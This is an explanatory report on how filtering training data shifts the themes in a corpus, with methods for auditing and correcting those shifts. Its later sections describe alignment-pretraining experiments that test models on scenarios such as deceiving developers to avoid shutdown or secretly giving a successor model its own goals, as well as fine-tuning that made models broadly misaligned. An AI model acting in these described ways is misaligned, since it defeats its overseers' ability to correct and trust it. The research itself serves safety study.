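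The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 images led to more unsafe output when they made up 9.6% of the data than when they made up 1.2%. With the share held at 1.2%, reducing the number from 96,000 to about 12,000 made no significant difference.

All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each image appeared more often when the dataset was smaller. The 96,000 unsafe images appeared about eight times as often in the run with one million images. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained another model on data that was 0.6% unsafe and then doubled its training time. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the share of unsafe images matters even when the total exposure changes.

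That differs from the result for planted behaviours in language models, perhaps because training on the safe images also gave the image generators other ways to respond to the test prompts.

Even when the training data contained no images labelled unsafe, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe. To test whether this was because the filter had missed some unsafe images, the researchers removed every image that at least one of four classifiers flagged. The figure fell only to 13.6%. They also repeated the experiment with real photographs, because the main datasets consisted of pictures made by other image generators. When they trained on photographs that the original filter had labelled safe, 23.1% of the generated images were unsafe.

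The researchers think the model can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture. The text encoder, a separately trained component that interprets the prompt, also contributes. Replacing it with one designed to ignore unsafe content reduced the unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. Later training can also undo some of the benefit of filtering. Training the 0% model further on about 3,000 attractive, safe images raised its unsafe output to 25.3%, perhaps because it became better at producing realistic pictures.

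Filtering made almost no difference on safe prompts, for which about 1% of the output was unsafe with every dataset. But the gender shift in OpenAI's experiment appeared with an ordinary prompt about a chief executive. A harm filter may therefore reduce unsafe output mainly when people ask for harmful content, but have side effects for all users. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, but their quality scores do not measure who appears in the images.

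### What carries over to text

The share formula and density-ratio weighting apply to documents as well as images. A developer could train a weak classifier to distinguish unfiltered from filtered text, then use its scores to choose which surviving documents to show the model more often. The same limits would apply, so if a filter removed every clinic page about contraception, reweighting the remaining newspaper columns would not restore the medical advice.

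The shift is harder to measure in text, because there is usually no separate caption whose words can be counted. If a word list removes every page containing "sex", the count for that word falls to zero whether the pages were pornography or health advice. The developer needs another way to identify a page's subject, such as a topic classifier, which may make the same mistakes as the filter.

The GLIDE result also doesn't reliably indicate how large the effect is in language models. Harm filters for text barely changed women's share of the named people in a corpus, and Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on trained models to future work. A test of that effect would need prompts that leave gender open, such as the start of a story about an engineer, and would need to compare the results with training text that also leaves gender open.

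OpenAI's comparison of the two GLIDE models also didn't include anything like the post-training that turns a language model into an assistant, so it can't show whether a shift of this kind would persist after post-training.

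## How can a curator detect and correct a shift in themes?

A curator has to start an audit before the first filter runs, because measuring what a filter changed requires the original text. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what a corpus leaves out as well as what it contains. Storing every rejected page is expensive, but a random sample of a few million unfiltered pages is enough for most purposes. The curator runs every filter on the whole sample and records the scores, even for pages that an earlier filter would have rejected. The curator can then use the scores to work out what each filter would change if the filters ran in a different order or used different cut-offs.

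The curator then lists the themes to count before looking at any results. Someone who tests 10,000 words at the usual 5% significance level will find about 500 apparent shifts by chance even if nothing has changed, so a shift in one of 20 themes chosen beforehand is much better evidence. Because the list can only include themes that someone thought of, the curator also searches for unexpected shifts and uses a fresh sample to check any that turn up. Training models to see whether a shift affects their output comes last because it takes the most compute.

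### Counting words

Suppose a word list removes 80,000 of a million sampled pages, and the curator counts the pages that mention contraception.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions contraception | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Does not | 79,700 | 919,800 | 999,500 |
| All pages | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

The simplest measure is a keyword ratio, which is a keyword's share of the data after filtering divided by its share before. Here the share falls from 0.05% to 0.022%, an amplification factor of 0.43.

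The log-odds ratio compares the odds of removal for pages with and without the word:

log-odds ratio = ln((300/200) / (79,700/919,800)) ≈ 2.85

The log odds ratio would be 0 if the filter treated both kinds of page alike. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of the four counts. That gives 0.09, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this result.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Dodge and colleagues used for their 22 identity patterns, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

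PMI = ln(P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)))

This equals the logarithm of the word's removal rate divided by the average removal rate, or ln(60%/8%) ≈ 2.0.

PMI exaggerates the importance of very rare words. If a word occurs on only one page and the filter happens to remove that page, the word scores ln(100%/8%) ≈ 2.5, more than contraception. Wettig and colleagues compare topics with formats using a normalised version that divides PMI by ln(1/P(both)). This version ranks contraception higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.18 for the one-off word.

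PMI also doesn't measure how much text the filter removes overall. If a filter removed 1% of all pages and 7.5% of the pages that mention contraception, the PMI would still be 2.0, but the amplification factor would be 0.93 instead of 0.43. A curator should therefore convert a high PMI back into retention rates before deciding whether the shift matters.

All three measures count a word, which is only a rough guide to a theme. They would miss a page that uses ordinary words to portray a group in a hostile way, and they would count a page about Turkey the country together with one about roasting a turkey.

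### Counting subjects

Clustering groups pages with similar content without a list of themes. Dodge and colleagues clustered only the text that C4's word list removed. Their clusters show which subjects the filter caught, but a subject may form a large cluster of removed pages just because it is common on the web. A curator can avoid this problem by clustering the whole sample before filtering and then calculating the share of each cluster that the filter keeps.

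Automatic clustering groups pages mostly by topic and much less by format, meaning the type of page. Wettig and colleagues compared automatic clusters with their own topic and format labels on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The clusters scored about 0.46 against topics and 0.13 against formats, and using 576 clusters instead of 24 barely changed the result. Clusters like these might therefore not show that a filter had replaced product reviews with press releases about the same products.

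A topic classifier's named categories make its results easier to compare between filters, but it can't detect a shift that its categories don't distinguish. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) added two labels to an existing set of 12: timeliness, or how long a page's information stays useful, and how closely a page is tied to one culture or place. Neither overlapped much with any older label, scoring at most 0.21 and 0.11 respectively on the same scale. An auditor with only the older labels could therefore miss much of a shift from news to timeless reference text.

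They also built a small classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens of a page and runs 50 times as fast as their main one. Its accuracy was 2.1% lower for timeliness but 17.4% lower for document type, so a fast classifier may be adequate for one theme and poor for another.

Once every page has a topic, a single number can summarise how far the whole distribution has moved. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in share:

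distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Here p is a topic's share before filtering and q is its share afterwards. The distance is the fraction of the text that would have to change topic to turn one mixture into the other.

Some of this distance is intended, because removing a category changes the mixture. In the earlier hypothetical corpus of toxic text, fiction, news and other writing, the distance was 10% when the filter removed only toxic text and 14% when it also removed 30% of the news. Leaving out the toxic category and rescaling the rest gives distances of 0% and 8%. The second calculation is more useful for an audit, because it excludes growth that is proportional across the remaining categories and measures only the effect of filtering them unevenly.

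Total variation distance barely changes when a very small category disappears. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the basis for the penalty in Wettig and colleagues' search for domain weights, is much more sensitive to such losses.

Neither measure can show whether a filter removed the right pages. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) studies ways of deleting training examples that resemble test questions, and measures how each method changes each source's share of the data. At one setting, hand review confirmed that 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes. A filter with that error rate could leave the source shares unchanged if it made mistakes equally often in every source.

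### Searching for unexpected shifts

A curator can train a classifier to tell kept pages from removed ones and examine which features it relies on. Mansour and Heckel (2024) did something similar with finished corpora in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. Their classifier, a language model with 160 million parameters, correctly identified whether a passage came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

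Much of the difference was in formatting. Accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4% when Mansour and Heckel stripped out line breaks, list markers and similar features, and a simpler method that only counted words reached 63.5%. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean the themes differ. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that responded mainly to punctuation but helped to separate ChatGPT's writing from human writing, because the ChatGPT samples in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Comparing kept and removed pages from one pipeline at least avoids differences in how two teams extracted the text.

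Classifiers of this kind also perform poorly when two corpora contain the same kinds of text in different proportions, a limitation that Mansour and Heckel acknowledge. With equal numbers of pages from each corpus, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × the total variation distance between the two corpora. If a theme doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% of pages and little else changes, even the best possible classifier will be right only 50.005% of the time. The curator would learn more from reading the pages with the most extreme scores than from the overall accuracy.

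Language models can also describe how two corpora differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 with samples from two sets of text and had it propose differences, such as "is military-related". A second model then checked how often each description was true of a larger sample. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced a description similar to a human's on 7% of 54 test problems without extra training, and on 61% with extra training and the checking step. The largest version reached 76%.

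Random samples from two overlapping corpora may be hard for a model to tell apart. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) therefore samples from the 5% of texts most typical of each corpus. These extreme examples make differences easier to spot but exaggerate their size, so the curator should measure any proposed difference on a random sample.

A newer method uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through a model with about 61,500 labelled features and recorded which features each text activated. They then subtracted one dataset's feature frequencies from another's and ranked the differences. In their tests, this method found larger differences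 than asking a language model to compare the datasets directly, which cost two to eight times as much.

The method can also find concepts that tend to occur together, which can help a curator detect changes in how a group is portrayed. After filtering, a group might make up the same share of a corpus while more of the text about it is offensive. In a set of internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language often occurred alongside those for race, gender and religion. A curator could compare how often such features occur together before and after filtering.

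The tool has serious limitations for this purpose. It accepts no more than 2,048 tokens per text, and some of its automatic labels are inaccurate. It also ranks features by the absolute difference in frequency, so a rare theme that doubles will appear far below a common one that grows slightly. Most importantly, the company that supplied the autoencoder had removed many of its harmful features, so the tool may be unable to detect some of the subjects that harm filters target.

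### How many pages does a rare theme need?

Suppose a theme occurs on one page in 10,000, and a curator wants to detect a 10% change in its share. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate random samples of n pages each, the requirement is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% and 80% standards. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00011, n is about 16 million. Each sample then contains only about 1,600 to 1,800 pages with the theme, and the samples must be this large because those counts vary randomly.

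A curator who has recorded the filter's decisions can avoid much of this variation by following the same pages through the filter. If the filter keeps 90% of all pages, a 10% fall in the theme's share means the filter keeps only 81% of the theme's pages. The curator needs about 100 pages with the theme to detect that, from a sample of about a million. If the filter keeps only 10% of all pages, detecting the same fall takes about 7,000 pages with the theme, from a sample of around 70 million.

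These calculations assume that pages are independent, but a single website may have thousands of pages built from one template. Treating those pages as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate margins of error. A corpus auditor could resample whole websites in the same way.

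### Correcting for classifier error

Nobody can read 16 million pages, so a curator has to use a classifier to find the theme, and its false positives can easily outnumber the genuine cases. If one page in 10,000 contains the theme, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate will flag about ten of those 10,000 pages by mistake and at most one correctly.

If a classifier flags a fraction s of the pages with the theme and a fraction f of those without it, the share it flags follows the same formula as a filter's removal rate. Solving that formula for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was originally for medical screening tests:

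true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

For example, if s is 90%, f is 0.1% and the classifier flags 0.109% of pages, the true share is about 0.01%.

If a classifier has the same error rates on two corpora, much of the error cancels when a curator subtracts one flagged share from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows that this difference equals (s − f) times the true difference, where s is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The error does not cancel in the ratio of the flagged shares, so the apparent amplification factor is closer to 1 than the true one. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a theme that grows from 1 to 1.1 pages in 10,000 raises the flagged share from about 11 to 11.1 pages in 10,000. The true factor is 1.10, but the apparent one is 1.009. Detecting that change with two separate samples would take about 174 million pages in each.

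Assuming that both corpora have the same error rates is also risky, because a filter can change how common the pages easily mistaken for the theme are. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11% and the curator corrects the second corpus with the old rate, the theme will seem to have doubled.

The correction also needs precise error rates. If the classifier flags ten of 10,000 pages that people have judged free of the theme, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, a range 13 times as wide as the theme's entire share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* corrects its estimates using 164 labelled pairs, and sets any estimate to zero if the flagged share is below 3.2%, the classifier's estimated false-positive rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each side of a comparison separately. The resulting difference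 could be anywhere between −14.6 and +19.7 percentage points, so the data did not show which side was higher.

A better approach is to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, where they are very rare. It first selects likely reports, then corrects for error only among those, where the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher. Similarly, a broad keyword search might reduce the curator's 10,000 pages to ten while keeping the one that contains the theme. The theme would then make up 10% of the pages, and a false-positive rate of even a few percent would be manageable. The curator still has to check a sample of the rejected pages, since the correction can't account for pages the search missed.

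Pinterest uses a related method, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample. Each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the oversampling does not bias the estimate. In three policy areas, the oversampling increased the proportion of violations in the sample by between 6 and 11.4 times.

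The score should not influence selection too strongly. In a simulation, making an item's chance of selection proportional to its score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the margin 2.9 times wider than proportional selection did, because a few items with very low chances of selection dominated the estimate.

### Testing the shift on models

Once a curator has found a shift, they can test whether it matters by comparing a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data. But filtering also reduces the amount of unique text, so a difference between the models may come from that reduction rather than the shift in themes. To separate the two effects, the curator can train a third model on the original data with the same number of tokens removed at random, giving all three models the same training token budget.

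*MM-DataLoop* (2026), a study of post-training for models that handle both text and images, shows how much a random-deletion control can change the conclusion about a filter. Removing 9,967 examples that an automatic checker had flagged raised the average score by 0.49 points. Removing the same number at random raised it by an average of 0.28 points across three runs. Random deletion therefore produced more than half of the filter's apparent benefit, and the remaining 0.21 points were less than the standard deviation of the random runs, which was 0.28 points.

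In other cases, a filter does much better than its control. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares a pretraining filter with random selection at two model sizes. The filter's advantage on reasoning tests was 4.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger. Removing test questions that also appeared in the training data barely changed this advantage, so memorised answers do not explain it.

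A simple random control still has a different mix of topics from the filtered corpus. The curator can add a topic-matched control by randomly removing as much text from each topic as the filter removed. If a model trained on this control behaves like one trained on the filtered corpus, the change in topic shares is enough to explain the filter's effect. If it doesn't, the filter's choice of pages within topics must also matter. The second result would be more likely for a word list that deletes clinic pages, because the list changes who is writing about health more than it changes the amount of health text.

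Matching can be impossible if the filter removed nearly everything on a subject. *ReuScope* (2026), a study of medical images, compares the effect of removing training images similar to particular test images with the effect of removing less similar ones from the same groups. It excludes groups without enough images for a match. It makes three random selections for the control and subtracts any change that appears on unrelated test images. A study of themes could use the same design, with prompts about the theme and prompts about other subjects.

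Two models trained on identical data can still differ because of their random starting values and the order of the text. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the curator trains k models of each kind, the smallest difference they are likely to detect is roughly:

2.8 × σ × √(2/k)

With three runs of each kind and the variation in *MM-DataLoop*, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.6 points. Detecting a difference of 0.21 points would take about 27 runs of each kind, which few developers could afford for a large model. Varshney and colleagues used two seeds per setting in their small test runs, which is reasonable for choosing promising filters but would miss subtle effects.

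The prompts should leave room for the theme without calling for it, so that its appearance depends on the model. Mansour and Heckel used the most open prompt possible, a single token, to generate text from three base models, one trained on each of RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Their classifier, trained on the original corpora, identified the source of 89.2% of the generated passages, compared with 89.8% of passages from the corpora themselves. The overall differences between corpora, including their formatting, therefore survive in the output of base models.

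They also used this method to estimate the domain shares in two models' training data. The estimates were close for most sources, but the classifier mistook some ordinary Common Crawl text for C4, which is also drawn from Common Crawl. A curator could similarly use a topic classifier to check whether an implicit mixture has reached the model.

The choice of test can also affect whether filtering appears to work. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, removed examples they expected to cause bad behaviour from UltraChat, a post-training dataset. In most cases, models trained on the remaining data chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice questions than models trained on all of it, but they behaved little better in open-ended conversations.

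The same study tested whether reading a dataset is enough to predict how training on it will change a model's behaviour. Its best method was 69.7% accurate at predicting whether training would make a particular kind of bad behaviour more common, compared with 50% for guessing. Advanced language models did little better than chance when asked directly. Such forecasts might help a curator decide which models to train first, but they are too unreliable to replace the training. They were also made for post-training datasets, which are much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

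### Separate thresholds for each topic

If the audit finds a harmful shift, the curator may be able to fix the filter rather than rebalance its output. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that sends any page with at least two blocked terms to a trained classifier instead of deleting it. This can save harmless pages, but the classifier may let through some text the developer wanted to remove.

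A curator can replace a quality filter's single cut-off with a separate one for each topic. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3. They divided their web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 levels of quality. Each topic had its own curve, which set how often to repeat text at each level. In their example, the curve leaves out the worst 40% of a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. The average height of the curve determines how much text the topic supplies.

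Ettinger and colleagues chose topic shares based on test results and used these curves to reach them. A curator could instead restore the original shares by keeping the same fraction of every topic, but this can lower the quality of the data. For example, keeping 15% of every topic with FineWeb-Edu's filter would discard about three quarters of the science and technology text the filter had selected and accept five times as much entertainment, including pages it rated poorly.

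Separate thresholds for each topic also can't restore the balance within a topic. If clinic pages and newspaper columns both count as health, a filter could keep the right amount of health text and still remove most of the clinic pages.

Harm filters need a different rule, because harmful text is more common in some topics than others. A filter that removed the same fraction of pages from every topic would keep more harmful text in one topic or delete more harmless text in another. A fairer target is to remove the same fraction of harmless pages from every topic. The curator would need a labelled sample of harmless pages from each topic, and more harmful text would get through in topics where harmful and harmless pages are hard to tell apart.

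### Topic-matched replacement

A curator can also replace each page the filter removes with a page on the same topic that passed the filter. This restores the size of the corpus and its topic shares. It has much the same effect as density-ratio weighting, except that the curator names the topics instead of relying on a classifier to detect what changed.

*Alignment Pretraining* replaced the documents it filtered out with random ones from the rest of the corpus. This suited an experiment designed to remove AI discourse, but it spread the replacements across every other subject. Topic-matched replacement would have used whatever writing about AI had passed the filter.

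The main drawback is that pages are repeated, including any harmful ones the filter missed, as in the earlier example of hostile documents about AI. Adding new pages from an unused part of the crawl avoids the repetition but doesn't restore the balance within the topic.

### Masking passages

A filter can also act on part of a page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests two ways of doing this. Loss masking keeps the unwanted tokens as context but does not train the model to predict them. The other method replaces those tokens with a special marker, which removes them from the context too but can leave sentences that no longer make sense.

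Masking could preserve most of a long page that a word list would delete because of one word. It keeps the surrounding subject matter, the author's dialect and the page's format, none of which topic-matched replacement can guarantee. But it can't preserve a theme that appears only in the masked passages. If a classifier masks every explicit sentence on a clinic's page about sexual health, the model might learn little from the page beyond details such as the clinic's opening hours.

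The curator also needs a classifier that works on individual tokens or passages, and should calculate each theme's share using only the tokens that the model is trained to predict. Otherwise, the audit would count all of a masked page about health, even though the model may learn to predict only half of its words.

### Adding text

Once every example of a theme is gone, only adding new text can restore it. In the word-list example, pages about contraception fell from 500 in a million to 200 in 920,000. Returning them to their original share would take about 260 new pages, or 260,000 for a corpus a thousand times larger. The curator can choose what the new pages contain, so they could all be medical advice instead of a mixture of advice and argument.

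A health service might license its website as a source of new pages, but there may not be 260,000 suitable pages to license. A language model could write them cheaply, but they would probably share that model's style and omissions. Mansour and Heckel found evidence of this in post-training. A classifier could distinguish an open model's answers from GPT-4o's 97.4% of the time, but only 79.8% of the time after they trained the open model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts.

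Adding text chosen by a new measure of value can cause another shift in themes. Varshney and colleagues searched pages that a standard quality score had ranked too low, and kept those whose information would not go out of date. Models trained on these pages did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on the unselected pages. But about 84% of the most timeless pages were reference or educational text, while about 89% of the most time-sensitive were news. A curator who used this method to recover lost text would bring back encyclopedia-style writing and almost no journalism, so the corrected corpus needs the same audit as the filtered one.

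## What happens when text is removed to make a model safer?

Most of the filters described so far remove text because it is offensive or badly written. Some developers also remove text because of what a model might do after learning from it. They may want to stop a model from imitating the misbehaving AI systems it reads about, or from learning facts that could help someone make a weapon. These filters also discard a lot of harmless writing on related subjects. Researchers have measured how such filtering affects models much more carefully than how it changes the balance of the corpus.

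### Text about misbehaving AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them to avoid a shutdown. Training text describes many such systems, from HAL 9000 in science fiction to the scheming models in safety research. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what an AI assistant would do, based partly on these portrayals. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which models behave badly partly because people have written that they will.

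*Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test of this hypothesis. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Midtraining is a final stage of pretraining, and here it used longer documents, higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions. They trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data filtered with a blocklist to remove text about AI. They trained two more on the unfiltered data with about 1% synthetic documents added, which described AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

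To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published work about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. For 2,671 questions based on articles, podcasts and similar sources, the researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the models learned more than the answers to particular questions.

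The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. A model that guessed would choose it 50% of the time.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, then aligned-AI documents added | 4% | 4% |

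Filtering made misaligned choices less common on both sets of questions, but adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced them much more. Those documents helped almost as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

Each result comes from a single training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The paper's error estimates cover differences between prompt wordings, but not between repeated runs. The unfiltered model also most strongly favoured answers because of their position. The researchers averaged over both answer orders, so this bias would pull its score towards 50%, but it probably explains little of the gap. If the model chose the first option 60% of the time, the top of the range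 for most prompts, correcting for this would lower its score only from 45% to about 43%.

The kind of text added also mattered. Adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, reduced misaligned choices much less than adding documents about high-stakes decisions did. The researchers suggest that many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and that the stories' low-stakes scenes may be too different from the test questions. This fits the idea that a model relies mostly on text similar to its prompt. A count of "positive portrayals of AI" would therefore combine texts with very different effects.

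### What did the AI filter amplify?

The researchers wrote the blocklist by hand and accepted many false alarms to catch as much hostile writing about AI as possible. Any one of about 220 entries was enough to remove a page. These entries included the names of fictional AIs such as Skynet, AI companies and safety organisations, as well as general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The list also removed any page that combined a term for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with one of 336 other terms, such as "dangerous", "kills" or "goals". These rules would remove a school's page about building a robot if it also mentioned the team's goals for the season, and probably a page about electrical transformers.

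The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The removed text was mainly about science, software, ecology, the military and government. One example in the paper is a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, after which the guest imagines a war between humans and another intelligent species.

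Across the whole corpus, the filter could amplify a theme by at most about 10%, so the larger shift was probably within writing about AI. The general terms would have removed most technical writing along with the hostile pages, leaving text that mentioned a robot or an AI system without any technical or negative words, such as an advertisement for a robot vacuum cleaner. If so, casual and favourable mentions became a much larger share of the remaining writing about AI. The hostile share probably did not rise, because the filter's rules target hostile pages more heavily than neutral ones.

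These are inferences from the rules, because the paper's description of the filter gives no counts of the themes that remained. The researchers labelled 529 documents, including hostile, neutral and favourable writing about AI and pages on other subjects. They aimed for a blocklist that would catch all 230 hostile documents while removing less than 10% of the training data. They do not report how many of the neutral or favourable documents it kept, a figure that would have given a first estimate of the shift. They released the filtered corpora, so someone else could still count the themes.

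### Separating removal from replacement

Random documents replaced the flagged ones, so filtering changed several things at once. The filtered model trained on almost no hostile text about AI, much less neutral text about AI, and somewhat less text about software and the military. It also trained on about 46 billion tokens of repeated text on other subjects. Any of these changes could have affected its answers.

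Repetition is the least likely explanation, because Muennighoff and colleagues found little harm from a few passes over the same data. A control that removes text at random would test this directly. A second control could remove the same amounts of science, software and military text but keep writing about AI. If misaligned choices also fell in that model, removing hostile portrayals of AI might not explain the drop.

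Neither control would separate the effect of removing hostile text about AI from the effect of removing neutral text about it. To do that, the researchers would need to train one model with the hostile text replaced by extra neutral writing about AI, and another with the neutral text replaced by extra hostile writing. If the self-fulfilling hypothesis is right, the first model should make fewer misaligned choices and the second should make more. At the paper's estimate of about $35,000 per model, all four controls would cost about $140,000.

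There is some evidence that the filtered model knew less about AI in general. When it was told to answer a personality test as an AI, its answers were closer to random than those of the other models. The researchers attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. But ignorance alone would push its rate of misaligned choices on the two-choice questions towards 50%, and the rate was only 31%. With few examples of AI behaviour, it may have relied on what it had learned about honesty from text about people.

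If a model follows the balance of similar text, filtering should reduce the odds of a misaligned choice (its probability divided by that of an aligned choice) at least as much when aligned documents are added, because they would make up for the neutral writing that the filter removes. On the article questions, filtering divided the odds by 1.8 without the added documents and by 2.3 with them, as predicted. On the textbook questions, it divided the odds by 2.4 without them and by only 1.5 with them, which does not fit the prediction. With one run per model, these differences could be due to chance.

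### Does post-training swamp the effect?

Post-training teaches an assistant how to behave, so it might override what a model has learned from stories about AI. To test this, the researchers put all their models through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions before and after post-training. In the last column, the prompt also told the model it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". Models labeled "late" received their synthetic documents in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining.

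| Training data | Base model | After post-training | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned-AI documents, late | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned-AI documents, late | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Filtered, aligned-AI documents throughout | 4% | 16% | 7% |

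The researchers respond that the benefit of the aligned documents survived. With the added instruction, the model trained on them was still 25 percentage points below the unfiltered one. The difference also remained after the researchers trained the models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice material. The effect of filtering was less durable, as its 14-point advantage over the unfiltered model shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the prompt. Among models trained on aligned documents, filtering no longer made a consistent difference.

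The post-training in this experiment was also a weak test of the objection. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. It also did not include reinforcement learning, which is now common at large AI companies. The researchers also tested two models from the Allen Institute for AI that had not trained on the synthetic documents. With the added instruction, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and OLMo 3 13%. These models differ from the experiment's own models in many other ways, but their scores suggest that ordinary training can sometimes achieve what the aligned documents did.

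Later training on bad medical, financial or sports advice removed the benefit completely. All the models became broadly misaligned, and none of the changes to pretraining consistently protected them.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for post-training to correct, as in the experiment with posts from 4chan. But this does not explain why the model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training and with no change in the share of misaligned documents. The researchers could not account for that drop. By contrast, adding misaligned documents late left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one.

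The late documents also show that auditors can misjudge a theme's effect if they only measure its share of the whole corpus. These documents made up about 0.1% of all the models' training tokens, compared with about 1% when the researchers spread documents throughout training. Yet they changed the base models more, perhaps because they made up half of the last billion tokens.

### Removing knowledge of weapons

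Dangerous knowledge may be easier to filter out than bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that this is because facts about viruses are precise and can be learned from only a small part of the corpus, so removing that part keeps a model from learning them. A tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. This would explain why filtering worked well in the paper's biology experiments but has had mixed results for toxic text. The results for AI discourse fall in between, since filtering reduced misaligned choices but adding text reduced them more.

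Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise such text and removed every document that scored above a cut-off. They then trained paired models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They built the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents. They therefore replaced the removed documents with new ones rather than repeats, but did not match the replacements to the removed text by subject.

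At the chosen cut-off, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance did not drop significantly on general knowledge, predicting prose or code, or ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Stricter filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. The post does not report how much text the filter removed, so the filter's amplification factors are unknown.

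The Anthropic experiment also shows why a filter needs testing on real web pages. Chen and colleagues first compared six kinds of classifier on documents made up of a language model's answers to harmless science questions and harmful weapons questions. The best was a much larger model with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed documents and false alarms. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They think the generated test documents may have been too different from real ones.

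### How much biology was lost?

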